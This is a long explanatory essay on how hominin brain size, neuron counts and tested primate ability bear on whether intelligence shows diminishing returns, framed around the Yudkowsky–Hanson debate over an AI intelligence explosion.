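# Brain Size, Genome Size and Returns to Intelligence in Hominid Evolution

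## The question and the quantities it involves

Hominins are the members of the human line after it split from the chimpanzee line, about six to seven million years ago. For about the first half of that time, their brains stayed close to the size of an ape's. Then, over roughly three million years, they grew to three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's. The genome, all the DNA an animal inherits, hardly changed in length and is about three billion letters long in both humans and chimpanzees.

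The abilities of humans and chimpanzees seem to differ by much more than a factor of four. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the artificial intelligence (AI) theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) gave the usual example that humans landed on the Moon and chimpanzees didn't. So a fourfold increase in brain tissue, with no change in the length of the DNA, came with a far larger change in what the species could do. It isn't obvious whether that makes intelligence easy or hard to evolve. A fourfold increase looks small for a change that led to a space programme, but it took millions of years of natural selection, and no other living species has done the same.

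The answer matters outside anthropology because it may apply to minds in general. If ability rises more and more slowly as brains grow or selection accumulates, then improving minds may be hard, whether through genetic engineering, drugs, brain implants or AI design. If ability instead keeps pace with brain growth and selection, a process that can improve minds at all might continue well past the human level.

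### Names and dates

Older books, and nearly everyone in the debate on AI, write "hominid" where biologists now write "hominin". "Hominid" once covered only humans and their extinct relatives. Biologists later moved the great apes into the same family, Hominidae, and so needed a narrower word for the human line. Four groups come up again and again (all dates are approximate, and new fossils shift them):

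- *Australopithecus*, 4.2 to 2 million years ago: several African species that walked upright and had brains not much larger than a chimpanzee's.
- *Homo erectus*, 1.9 million to 110,000 years ago: a larger-brained species that spread from Africa across much of Asia.
- Neanderthals, 400,000 to 40,000 years ago: a side branch in Europe and western Asia that interbred with our own ancestors, with brains as large as ours or larger.
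- *Homo sapiens*, from 300,000 years ago: living people and their immediate ancestors.

The boundaries between such groups are partly conventional, which affects any comparison of the gaps between them. Yudkowsky allows 3.2 million years between *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*. That places *Australopithecus* five million years ago, earlier than the oldest fossils that most anthropologists assign to it. Measured between the first appearances in the list, the gaps are about 2.3 and 1.6 million years. The later gap is shorter on either set of dates, which is what Yudkowsky's argument requires.

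### Four different curves

In economics, "returns" means how much an output rises when an input rises, so whether intelligence has diminishing returns is a definite question only once someone names the input and the output. People arguing about hominins use at least four such pairs and switch between them without noticing.

One quantity is the cognitive return on brain size, which is the gain in ability from a larger brain of unchanged design. Design, which Yudkowsky calls "algorithms", covers everything about a brain except its size, including its wiring, its cell types, how it develops and how it learns. To measure the return directly, one would have to enlarge a chimpanzee's brain fourfold, change nothing else, and see what the animal could do. Nobody can run that experiment, and in hominid evolution design changed along with size. Yudkowsky thinks that design accounts for most of the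 difference between the species. If so, a plot of ability against brain size from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* doesn't show this return, because each point belongs to a different design.

Genome length is a poor measure of the genetic input to ability because it barely changed during hominid evolution, and a genome's sequence can change without changing its length. The relevant quantities are how much of the sequence changed and how much of that change concerned brains. A plot of ability against genome length would be almost vertical, but this would not show an extremely high return on DNA.

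Ability can also be measured against cumulative selection, the total natural selection applied to a trait over a period. This is the relevant input for working out how much selection each improvement required. Fossils can be dated, but they don't show how much selection took place, so people use time as a proxy. This works only if selection on brains stayed about equally strong throughout. If it strengthened, a late million years contains more selection than an early one, and progress that looks steady over time may have required more and more selection for each improvement.

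The last quantity is the fitness return on cognition, which is how many more surviving offspring a more able animal leaves. Fitness need not track ability closely. Yudkowsky's example is the twentieth-century mathematician John von Neumann, who had one child although many colleagues thought him the cleverest person alive.

Natural selection acts on brain size only through two of these links, from size to ability and from ability to offspring. Diminishing returns in one link can be offset by increasing returns in the other. Suppose that ability rises as the square root of brain size, and that the advantage in offspring rises as the square of ability. A brain four times as large then gives twice the ability and four times the advantage. Someone who could observe only that the advantage rose in proportion to brain size could not tell that ability rose more slowly. Yudkowsky draws the same distinction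 and concedes that a limit on how much larger brains benefited their owners doesn't reveal which link imposed it.

The Moon landing was the achievement of a species, or of a civilisation, so it is not a point on any of these curves. Yudkowsky points out that humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees and communicate far better. Any part of the achievement that is credited to population size or writing can't also be credited to the individual brain.

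### The shapes that returns can take

Returns are linear when output grows by the same factor as input, so doubling the input doubles the output. They are superlinear when output grows by a larger factor and sublinear when it grows by a smaller one. With sublinear returns, each added unit of input yields less than the one before. Logarithmic returns are a strong form of sublinear returns in which each doubling of the input adds the same amount of output. The table gives an example of each, with every curve set to start at 1.

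| Input | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superlinear (input squared) | 1 | 4 | 16 | 256 | 4,096 |
| Linear | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| Sublinear (square root of input) | 1 | 1.4 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Logarithmic (half a unit per doubling) | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Logarithmic returns often appear in the debate as the equivalent claim that linear gains in performance require exponentially more resources. In the bottom row, outputs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 units require inputs of 1, 4, 16 and 64.

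The square-root and logarithmic rows agree at inputs of 1 and 4, and differ by less than a tenth of a unit in between. Above 4 they diverge permanently. Hominin brain sizes span only about a fourfold range, so even with a perfect measure of ability and a fixed brain design, it would be hard to tell mildly diminishing returns from severely diminishing ones on that range alone.

There is also no perfect measure of ability, and the shape of a curve depends on the scale used for the output. Yudkowsky notes that exponentially more computing power lets an unchanged chess program search linearly deeper, and that its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, seems to rise linearly as well. Returns are therefore logarithmic on the Elo scale. But a fixed gap in Elo points corresponds to a fixed ratio in the odds of winning (leaving draws aside), and 120 points roughly doubles those odds.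 If each doubling of the hardware added 120 points, returns would be logarithmic in rating and linear in odds for the same games. Any claim that hominin ability rose "linearly" also depends on a choice of scale, which is usually unstated.

A different confusion is to mistake growth over time for returns. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) sorts growth over time into logarithmic, linear, exponential and faster kinds, but a curve over time can have a different shape from the curve of returns. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of that article reports that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, an increase of about 33 million times, while exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains on problems such as chess, Go and weather prediction. Performance that rises in a straight line over the years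 can therefore show logarithmic returns to hardware. Steady progress in the fossil record could likewise reflect linear or logarithmic returns, depending on how selection changed over the same period.

### How the debate began

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Later debate has largely been about whether each round of improvement would add enough ability to bring about the next. Hominin evolution entered that debate as one of the few known cases in which a process greatly increased the ability of minds.

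Yudkowsky introduced these quantities in 2008, in an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias* that ran from June to December. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Yudkowsky was answering a common objection, that a machine might need to rewrite itself exponentially more for each linear improvement. Yudkowsky replied that selection pressure on hominids had been roughly constant, and that equal steps of improvement didn't seem to have taken exponentially longer. Constant pressure is a large assumption, and by 2013 Yudkowsky thought that selection on brains had probably grown stronger over time and had to rebuild the argument to allow for that.

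In December 2008 Hanson wrote that Yudkowsky had "some story" about chimpanzee and human brain sizes showing that the design of minds escapes diminishing returns, and that he had yet to understand it. Yudkowsky answered that diminishing returns might well exist, but that evolution hadn't run into them on the way up to human intelligence. He pointed to the many visible flaws in human thinking, which a designer could correct, as a reason not to expect them just above that level. Hanson didn't see how that followed, and replied that one can tell a car's bumper is too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

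In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers named the disputed step the "proportionality thesis". It holds that, among systems of a certain class, an increase in intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. Chalmers found the thesis plausible but thought denying it was perhaps the most promising way to resist Good's argument. For example, a 10% gain in one generation might allow only 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. Gains that halve like this never compound to more than about 21%. In *The Singularity*, a reply to 26 commentaries on the original article, Chalmers expressed mild disappointment that none of them had focused on the thesis.

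Yudkowsky's 2013 report discussed the question at length and compared the range of possible answers to a nuclear pile, where the outcome depends on how many further fissions each fission sets off. The report calls the pessimistic end of this range an "intelligence fizzle". In this case, an AI that puts an amount of work *w* into improving itself gets back only log(*w*). It reinvests that and gets log(*w* + log(*w*)), and so on. With *w* at 1,000 and natural logarithms, the successive returns are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915, so reinvestment adds almost nothing. The blog of CITP, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, works through a gentler version in which the speed of improvement rises with the logarithm of intelligence. Intelligence then keeps growing forever, but only slightly faster than linearly.

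Yudkowsky knew of nobody who had argued seriously and at length that an intelligence explosion would fizzle. He recalled hearing people say that linear cognitive gains always need exponentially more hardware, but he had kept no references. Thorstad has since argued the sceptical case at length, though mainly with evidence from research and computing rather than fossils.

Yudkowsky concludes that hominid evolution shows no sign of diminishing returns up to the human level, and that a machine able to redesign itself should therefore be expected to improve very fast once it starts. Thorstad concludes that good ideas generally become harder to find as a field advances, and that nobody has given strong enough reasons to expect AI to be an exception. Hanson questions whether the hominin record is evidence about brains at all. In a 2011 summary, he attributed the human advantage to culture, the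 accumulation of insights that people pass on to one another, and held that explaining human dominance requires no great advance in brain architecture.

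## How much hominin brains grew, and what the extra size contained

Brains do not fossilize, so researchers estimate their size from the skull. The standard measure is endocranial volume, the volume inside the braincase, in cubic centimetres (cm³). Researchers usually measure it from an endocast, a model of the cavity moulded from the skull or built on a computer from scans. Where bone is missing or crushed, they have to reconstruct the shape first, and different researchers can get different volumes from the same fossil.

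A braincase holds fluid, membranes and blood vessels as well as the brain, so its volume is somewhat larger than the brain's. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (Miller, Barton and Nunn, 2019) used 1,478 cm³ for the human braincase, while earlier researchers who measured human brains directly got 1,252 and 1,268 cm³. The larger figure comes from 66 fossil skulls and the smaller ones from modern people, whose brains may be smaller, so the braincase's other contents may not account for the whole difference.

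The small number of skulls is a worse problem than measurement error. *Hominid Brain Evolution* (Schoenemann, 2013) lists only four adults for *Australopithecus afarensis*, which lived in eastern Africa more than three million years ago. Their braincases range from 387 cm³, for the skeleton known as Lucy, to 550 cm³, with an average of 457 cm³. With so few skulls, the standard 95% confidence interval for the species' average runs from 334 to 581 cm³. The fossil average for *Homo sapiens*, about 1,469 cm³, could therefore be anywhere from 2.5 to 4.4 times as large, before allowing for any error in the human figure.

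Researchers also differ over which skulls to count. Schoenemann lists the Kenyan skull KNM-ER 1470 at 752 cm³, while *The Evolution of Brain and Body Size in Genus Homo* (2026) leaves it out because of disputes over its distortion. Brain size can also vary greatly within a single species. Schoenemann lists one *Homo erectus* skull of 691 cm³ from about 1.55 million years ago and another of 1,067 cm³ from about 1.4 million years ago.

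### Threefold, fourfold and fivefold

Most of the averages below come from the 2026 paper. The figure for *Sahelanthropus*, the oldest known hominin, is Schoenemann's, and the one for living people is from *The big brain teaser* (Barras, 2024). The chimpanzee figure is a round number. The last two columns show how many times larger the average *Homo sapiens* brain is than each group's, based first on fossil skulls and then on living people. They are blank for groups that most researchers regard as side branches.

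| Group | Average age (million years) | Volume (cm³) | Skulls | Growth to fossil *H. sapiens* | Growth to living people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | living | about 380 | many | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | 6.5 | 365 | 1 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| *Ardipithecus ramidus* | 4.4 | 300 | 1 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| *Australopithecus anamensis* | 4.1 | 368 | 1 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.2 | 457 | 4 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
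| *Australopithecus africanus* | 2.5 | 465 | 7 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| *Homo habilis* | 1.8 | 609 | 6 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| *Homo erectus* | 1.0 | 949 | 29 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 0.3 | 1,282 | 9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| *Homo floresiensis* | 0.4 | 417 | 1 | | |
| *Homo naledi* | 0.3 | 545 | 3 | | |
| Neanderthals | 0.08 | 1,410 | 21 | | |
| *Homo sapiens*, fossil | 0.04 | 1,469 | 71 | | |
| *Homo sapiens*, living | living | 1,350 | many | | |

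Hominin brains grew threefold from Lucy's species to living people, over a little more than three million years. The increase is fourfold if measured from a chimpanzee or one of the earliest hominins to Ice Age *Homo sapiens*. A fivefold increase requires starting from *Ardipithecus*, and that figure depends on one skull.

The choice between a threefold and a fivefold increase matters less for an argument about returns than it seems to. A threefold increase is about 1.6 doublings and a fivefold increase is about 2.3, a difference of less than one doubling.

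Yudkowsky compares the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* with the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. The two steps added nearly equal brain volume, about 490 and 520 cubic centimetres if *Australopithecus afarensis* is the starting point. The earlier step was proportionally larger, since brains roughly doubled and then grew by only another 55% in the later one. But the later step was much quicker. Between the average ages in the table, volume grew by about 38% per million years up to *Homo erectus* and by about 61% per million years after that.

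### The growth sped up

More careful studies also find acceleration. In an analysis described by Barras, the anthropologist Gerhard Weber found that average brain volume rose slowly from 360 to 450 cm³ between seven and two million years ago. It then reached 1,350 cm³ by 110,000 years ago and peaked at 1,500 cm³ about 50,000 years ago. The final increase deserves less weight than the change two million years ago, because rates measured over short intervals tend to be faster than those measured over long ones, in which increases and decreases can cancel out.

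Miller and colleagues asked whether hominin brains grew faster than hominin bodies. They fitted the relation between brain volume and body mass in living non-human primates, accounting for the similarity of closely related species, and used it to predict each hominin's brain volume from its body mass. They predicted 438 cm³ for humans, but the actual volume is 1,478 cm³, which is 238% higher. Brain volume exceeded the prediction by 59% in *Australopithecus afarensis*, 121% in *Homo erectus* and 201% in Neanderthals.

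They then compared four models of how this excess arose, using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises complexity (lower is better). Random drift scored −14.6, a steady upward trend −17.6, acceleration without a trend −21.9, and an accelerating upward trend −23.4. The accelerating trend scored best, but its 1.5-point lead over acceleration alone is too small to choose between them with confidence. The analysis therefore supports acceleration more strongly than a consistent direction, and it is based on nine kinds of hominin.

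Brain size could have trended upward across species because each new species started with a larger brain than its predecessor and then stayed the same, or because brains grew gradually within each species. Puschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) tried to distinguish these possibilities in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*. ("Encephalization" means brain size relative to that expected for an animal's body size.) Using 285 skulls and 431 estimates of body mass, they compared each skull with the average for its own species, and separately compared the species averages with one another. Because many dates, classifications and family relationships are uncertain, they ran each analysis 1,000 times with different plausible versions of the data and the family tree.

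Brains grew over time within species. After accounting for this growth, there was no further trend over time between species, and the differences between species followed body mass. Brains also grew faster within later species than within earlier ones, and fastest in Neanderthals. Because the team analysed the logarithm of brain volume, this means that growth sped up in percentage terms as well as in cubic centimetres.

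Of the 285 skulls, 184 had no body mass data, so the team drew a value at random from the plausible range for each skull's species. Random values would tend to hide any link between brain and body size within a species. But large samples of living primates also show only a weak link, and the main result held in two dozen variations of the analysis.

Puschel and colleagues take the different rates as a sign that selection for larger brains was stronger in some species and periods than in others. They reject the idea of a single, weak and constant pressure, which is close to what Yudkowsky assumed in 2008 and later gave up. Accelerating brain growth isn't by itself evidence of increasing returns, since brain size is the input to ability and can grow for many reasons.

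### How much of the growth came from larger bodies

Larger animals usually have larger brains, and later hominins were larger than Lucy, who stood about 1.1 metres tall. *The Evolution of Brain and Body Size in Genus Homo*, which compares 16 fossil hominins with 224 living species of other primates, gives body size an unusually large role in brain growth. Doubling body mass goes with about 1.7 times the brain volume among the living primates, and about 2.4 times across seven species of *Homo*.

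Even the smallest species of *Homo* lie fairly close to the steeper line. The paper therefore argues that humans have both larger brains and larger bodies than earlier hominins, and that singling them out as more encephalized is misleading. On this view, the real change in proportions happened about three million years ago and applies to nearly all later hominins.

The paper's own averages make this hard to accept for the last million years. Average body mass is 61.6 kg for *Homo erectus* and 65.4 kg for fossil *Homo sapiens*, a difference of 6%. The line predicts a brain about 8% larger, but the actual difference is 55%. The line is also based on only seven points, and the body mass for one of them, *Homo heidelbergensis*, comes from a single estimate.

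Averages of this kind combine skulls and limb bones from different individuals. To avoid this, the paper also examines 32 fossils that each provide both brain size and a rough estimate of body mass, based on the size of the eye sockets. Humans and Neanderthals overlap heavily in this sample, which supports the paper's claim that humans aren't exceptional. Some humans, though, have larger brains than expected for their estimated body mass.

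The conflict with Miller and colleagues is smaller than it appears. They compare each hominin with other primates, and if brain size increases more steeply with body size in hominins than in other primates, larger hominins will exceed the size predicted from other primates by more. A human brain can therefore be extremely large for a primate of our body size but fairly ordinary for a large member of *Homo*.

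*Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size* (Venditti, Baker and Barton, 2024) fitted data on 1,504 mammal species and found that the baseline relationship between brain and body size is a curve when both are plotted as logarithms. Biologists had long assumed a straight line, which would mean that brain size follows a power of body size. Among larger mammals, a given proportional increase in body size comes with a smaller proportional increase in brain size, about 44% smaller at the top of the size range than at the bottom. A single curve fitted the data better than separate straight lines for each order of mammals.

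Measured against that curve, relative brain size on the branch leading to humans changed 23 times faster than the background rate for mammals. Primates in general had been evolving larger brains relative to their bodies for more than 55 million years. Brain size increased along more than 80% of the branches of the primate family tree, while body size increased along fewer than 65%.

Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025), in *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*, found much the same bend across 4,679 species, from insects to whales. For a sperm whale, a straight line predicts a brain of about 12 kg and the curve predicts about 7 kg. The actual brain weighs about 7.8 kg. They attribute the bend to variation within species, since in large-bodied species the bigger individuals have only slightly bigger brains.

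This bend describes how brain size changes with body size, which is different from the diminishing returns at issue in the debate on AI. The shallow slope in whales shows that a larger whale has little more brain than a smaller one, but not how much a whale would gain from a larger brain. Human brains also don't seem to be close to the largest that a mammal can grow, since an African elephant's is about three times as large.

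### Small brains, Neanderthals and a possible decline

Not every hominin species had a larger brain. *Homo floresiensis*, from the Indonesian island of Flores, had a brain of about 417 cm³, roughly the size of a chimpanzee's. It made stone tools and was still alive some 50,000 to 60,000 years ago. *Homo naledi*, from southern Africa, had a brain of about 545 cm³ and lived some 250,000 years ago, at the same time as people with much larger brains.

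One common view is that *Homo floresiensis* descends from larger hominins that shrank on the island, as large animals on islands often do. If its ancestors were *Homo erectus* of average size, its brain shrank by more than half. So selection could also favor smaller brains, and the increase in the table looks steady partly because of which species were included in the line of ancestors. But the trend that Puschel and colleagues found holds with or without the two small-brained species.

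Neanderthals' brains were about as large as those of the *Homo sapiens* who replaced them, so a larger brain isn't what distinguished the two species. Neanderthal brains were 4 to 6% larger than those of living people, but probably not larger than those of *Homo sapiens* of their own time. The 2026 paper gives 1,469 cm³ for fossil *Homo sapiens* and 1,410 cm³ for Neanderthals, a gap small enough to be an accident of sampling. Puschel and colleagues found that brains grew within both species, so part of the expansion happened separately in each lineage.

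Human brains may also have shrunk recently, from about 1,500 cm³ in the late Stone Age to 1,350 today. The anthropologist Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues analysed hundreds of skulls in 2021 and, as Barras reports, dated the drop to the last 3,000 to 5,000 years. DeSilva suggests that writing and complex societies reduced the demands on each person's memory and judgement. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data in 2022 and found no such drop, objecting that few of the skulls came from that period. A real decline would be only 10%, but it would still be notable because civilisation appeared and grew during or after it, without any increase in brain size.

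### Counting neurons

Brain volume is an indirect measure of the brain's capacity to process information. The number of neurons, the cells that carry and process signals, is a more direct measure, but neurons are hard to count.

*All brains are made of this* describes the newer of the two main methods for counting brain cells, the isotropic fractionator. Researchers break up preserved tissue in a detergent that destroys the cells' outer membranes but leaves their nuclei whole. They suspend the nuclei in a known volume of liquid, count those in small samples and scale the counts up to the whole volume. A marker protein distinguishes neurons from other cells. The older method, stereology, estimates the total from cells counted in systematically chosen slices.

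Miller, Balaram and colleagues (2014), in *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number*, got similar totals when they used stereology, the fractionator and a variant of the fractionator on the visual cortex of one chimpanzee. But the methods conflict in the largest brains. According to Avelino‐de‐Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, stereology gives whales more neurons in the cerebral cortex than humans have. Fractionator counts from related land mammals imply that whales have a few billion at most, well short of the human figure.

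The usual figure for a human brain is 86 billion neurons, from the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel's group. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* compares this with estimates of 28 billion for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas, which gives humans about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees. But Goriely (2024) points out in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that the human figure is an average of only four men's brains. A sample that small only narrows the average to between 73 and 99 billion. A different laboratory used the same method on five elderly women and got a range of 61 to 73 billion. Across the full range of both studies, humans have between 2.2 and 3.5 times as many neurons as the estimate for chimpanzees.

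Much of thinking depends on the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. The difference between the species is smaller here. Humans have about 16 billion cortical neurons, which *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* puts at roughly twice the number in other great apes. The human number is uncertain, since three studies in *The uniqueness of the human brain* average 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, and individuals differ by a factor of two or more. The ape figures are also not fully consistent, because eight billion cortical neurons out of 28 billion would be 29% of a chimpanzee's total, above the normal mammalian range of 12 to 25%.

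From chimpanzees to living people, brain volume grew about 3.6 times, the number of neurons about three times, and the number of cortical neurons perhaps only twice. The common description of human evolution as a fourfold increase in "brain" therefore fits volume better than neuron counts. If ability depends on cortical neurons, it improved over perhaps one doubling instead of nearly two. Each doubling would then have added more ability, provided that changes in the brain's design didn't produce the improvement.

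### A scaled-up primate brain?

Herculano-Houzel claims more broadly that the human brain is a "scaled-up primate brain", with the number of neurons that any primate would have in a brain that size. The claim rests on most primate neurons staying small as the brain grows. In most other mammals, neurons get bigger too, so their number grows more slowly than the brain does. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* reports that an owl monkey's brain is twice as heavy as a marmoset's and has about twice as many neurons, whereas doubling the mass of a rodent brain increases the number of neurons by only about 60%. A rodent would need a 45 kg brain to hold 100 billion neurons, roughly the number humans have in 1.4 kg.

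Larger brains bring diminishing returns in neuron number in rodents, but in primates neuron number grows almost in proportion to brain size. A fourfold increase in brain size gives a rodent about 2.6 times as many neurons and a primate about four times as many. This difference comes from how the brains are built, and it existed long before hominins appeared.

The location of neurons also matters. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times as many as in a human brain. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement, and only 5.6 billion were in the cortex.

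The human brain can be typical of a primate brain its size and still be unusually large for the human body. Herculano-Houzel's group once reported that its size is also close to typical, only 10% heavier than expected for a primate of human body mass. Miller and colleagues object that this calculation ignored the evolutionary relationships between species and included humans in the data used to set the expected value, which pulled it towards the human one.

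The dispute over proportions is partly about what "unusually large" means. According to *Evolution of the human brain*, the cortex takes up about 80% of the brain's volume in humans and 40% in mice. But this share rises with brain size across primates, and humans are about where the trend predicts. Miller and colleagues found no special enlargement of the human neocortex, which makes up nearly all of the human cortex, relative to the rest of the brain. They did find two older shifts in proportions, one towards a larger neocortex in the common ancestor of monkeys, apes and tarsiers, and one towards a larger cerebellum in apes. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the ratio of cortical to other neurons in humans is also normal for a primate, and not the highest.

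Researchers agree less about the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. It is important for planning and self-control, so a large one could explain human abilities. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* cites old measurements by the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann, in which it makes up nearly 30% of the neocortex in humans and 17% in chimpanzees. According to Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016), a team that included Herculano-Houzel counted neurons instead and found that the region contains about 8% of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates.

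Schoenemann compares the sizes of human brain areas with those expected in a primate brain of human size. The areas that control movement directly are only a third as large as expected, and the primary visual area is about 60% as large. Since the neocortex as a whole is as large as expected, other parts of it must be larger than expected, and he thinks most of the extra is prefrontal.

These results don't entirely contradict one another, because a region can gain volume without gaining proportionally more neurons if its cells are more widely spaced or have more wiring between them. Researchers also draw the region's borders differently. But the difference matters a lot for the question of returns. If the neocortex grew about as much as the whole brain did, Brodmann's shares imply that the prefrontal cortex grew about sixfold between a chimpanzee-sized brain and a human one. The neuron counts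 imply that it only about doubled, along with the rest of the cortex.

The brain's design also changed at a finer scale. Schoenemann mentions a type of neuron that apes and humans share, but that only humans seem to have in one region at the front of the brain. Nobody knows yet whether this difference affects behaviour, but it means that a human brain is not exactly an enlarged chimpanzee brain, even if it has the predicted number of cells.

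### Wiring, delay and energy

For physical reasons, we should expect each addition to a brain to achieve less than the one before. Suppose a brain grows to four times its volume, with four times as many neurons and no change in design. Every distance inside it grows by the cube root of four, or about 1.6 times. Each neuron needs four times as many links to stay directly linked to the same share of the others. The whole brain then has 16 times as many links, each about 1.6 times as long, so about 25 times as much wiring has to fit into four times the space.

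Signals also take longer to arrive in a larger brain. They travel along axons, the long fibres that connect neurons, and thicker axons carry them faster. But according to Scientific American, doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and makes the signal only about 40% faster. To carry a signal 1.6 times as far in the same time, an axon would have to be about 2.5 times as wide. It would then fill ten times as much space and use about four times as much energy. The extra width would push neurons further apart, which would lengthen the axons again.

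Real brains avoid most of this because, as they get larger, each neuron connects directly to a smaller share of the others. Neurons with similar functions sit together in densely wired modules with few long links between them, and the left and right halves take on different tasks. Wiring still takes up a growing share of the space. Schoenemann reports that white matter, which consists mostly of axons, makes up over 40% of the cerebral cortex in humans and 21% in macaque monkeys. He adds that even this increase doesn't keep the different areas as directly connected as they are in smaller brains.

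A larger brain therefore becomes more specialised almost automatically. An equation that Mark Changizi and Shinsuke Shimojo fitted to 19 mammal species implies about 150 distinct cortical areas in humans and 100 in chimpanzees. Changizi thinks the extra areas are a way of coping with the wiring problem, not a sign of greater intelligence. Schoenemann thinks they matter for behaviour whatever their origin. If he is right, this side effect of the wiring problem may have been useful in itself.

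Smaller neurons would shorten the distances, but neurons can't shrink indefinitely. Axons produce signals through ion channels, tiny valves that sometimes open at random. A thick axon has so many channels that the random openings average out. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that in axons thinner than about 150 to 200 nanometres, a single random opening can set off a false signal. The thinnest axons in the brain are already close to that limit.

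Energy is limited as well. The human brain is about 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of its energy at rest, and communication between neurons accounts for about 80% of the energy the cortex uses. Considering these constraints together, the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian told Scientific American that a law of diminishing returns to adding brain cells is "very likely". Laughlin also expects diminishing returns, but doubts there is any hard limit comparable to the speed of light.

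This is a good argument for the direction of the effect, but it doesn't establish the effect's size. Balasubramanian doesn't offer a curve that relates brain size to ability, and the penalties in the worked example are for a brain that keeps all its connections, which no growing brain does. Larger brains are also more efficient in some ways. A signal carries more information when it could have taken more paths, so neurons can fire less often. The delays are modest over the hominin range anyway, because a fourfold increase in volume lengthens distances by only 60%.

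The argument also assumes that brain design stays fixed, and the small neurons of primates show how much space a change in design can save. Across mammals, neurons tend to be sparser in larger brains. *Of mice and men* reports about 25,700 neurons per cubic millimetre in one region of human cortex and 137,600 in the same region in mice. But the human neurons there have many more branches, which may partly compensate for the greater distance between neurons. Physics can therefore make enlargement alone an inefficient way to improve a brain without making better brains hard to evolve.

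Comparative studies have so far found little evidence of these drawbacks. Venditti and colleagues tested whether wiring explains why the curve of brain size against body size flattens in the largest mammals. In the 104 species with suitable data, a measure of how directly a brain's parts connect had no detectable effect on the flattening. The curve flattened for grey matter, which holds the cell bodies, as well as for white matter. This would not be expected if thicker axons or their insulation were the cause. Metabolic rate helped predict brain size in 572 species, but accounting for it didn't remove the flattening either.

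## How tested ability varies with brain size

Finding out how fast the returns to a larger brain diminish requires comparing brain size with measured ability. Researchers have made this comparison across species and among living people, whose brains differ in design far less than those of different species.

### Primates in the laboratory

Biologists long ranked animals by encephalization quotient (EQ), an animal's brain size divided by the size expected for a mammal of its body mass. They reasoned that a larger body needs more brain to run it, so only the excess is free for thinking. EQ is also attractive because it puts humans first. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues give our species a value of 7 to 8, compared with about 3 for whales and dolphins and 1.3 for the African elephant, close to a squirrel's.

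In 2006, the psychologist Robert Deaner and his colleagues pooled published experiments to check whether EQ predicts how well non-human primates do on tests. They looked for a single ranking of genera (groups of closely related species) that would fit the results of many tasks. According to *The ten-million-year explosion* (Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues, 2023), one ranking held in more than 80% of cases, with the great apes at the top.

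The next year Deaner's team compared the scores behind that ranking with several measures of the brain. Overall brain size predicted the scores best, while EQ and the size of the neocortex relative to the rest of the brain did not predict them. The announcement *Bigger is smarter* (2007) adds that correcting for body size may be a mistake. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* points out that EQ ranks capuchin monkeys and gorillas in the opposite order from their abilities.

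Deaner told Grand Valley State University, where he worked, that the team had too few species to settle whether body size matters, and that some correction for it is probably necessary. Without one, we would expect elephants and whales to be smarter than people.

*A farewell to EQ* proposes a much smaller correction for body size. It uses primate species in which males and females differ greatly in body size, and assumes that the two sexes need different amounts of brain for the same ability. Within these species, brain size rises roughly as body mass to the power 0.27, so an animal with twice the body mass needs about 21% more brain to be equally capable. The EQ formula used by Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues has a power of 0.729, which would require 66% more. The smaller correction also fits the results of cognitive tests better than EQ does.

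Later work on memory gave a similar result. The ManyPrimates project, a multi-laboratory collaboration, tested short-term memory in 41 primate species and found no link with the social and ecological demands researchers had expected to matter. In *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates*, van Schaik, Jacobs and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data and found that total brain size predicted performance but EQ didn't. The link with brain size grew stronger when they removed species with few tested animals, as one would expect if noise in the scores had weakened it.

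### Behaviour in the wild, and scores for fossils

Another way to compare species is to count what they do in the wild. In 2011, Simon Reader and colleagues searched more than 4,000 articles for reports of primates using tools, extracting hidden food, inventing new behaviours, learning from one another and deceiving one another. Well-studied species have more such reports, so the counts need adjusting for research effort. A single factor accounted for 65% of the variation in the five counts. Its correlation with Deaner's laboratory scores was 0.48, so the two methods loosely agree.

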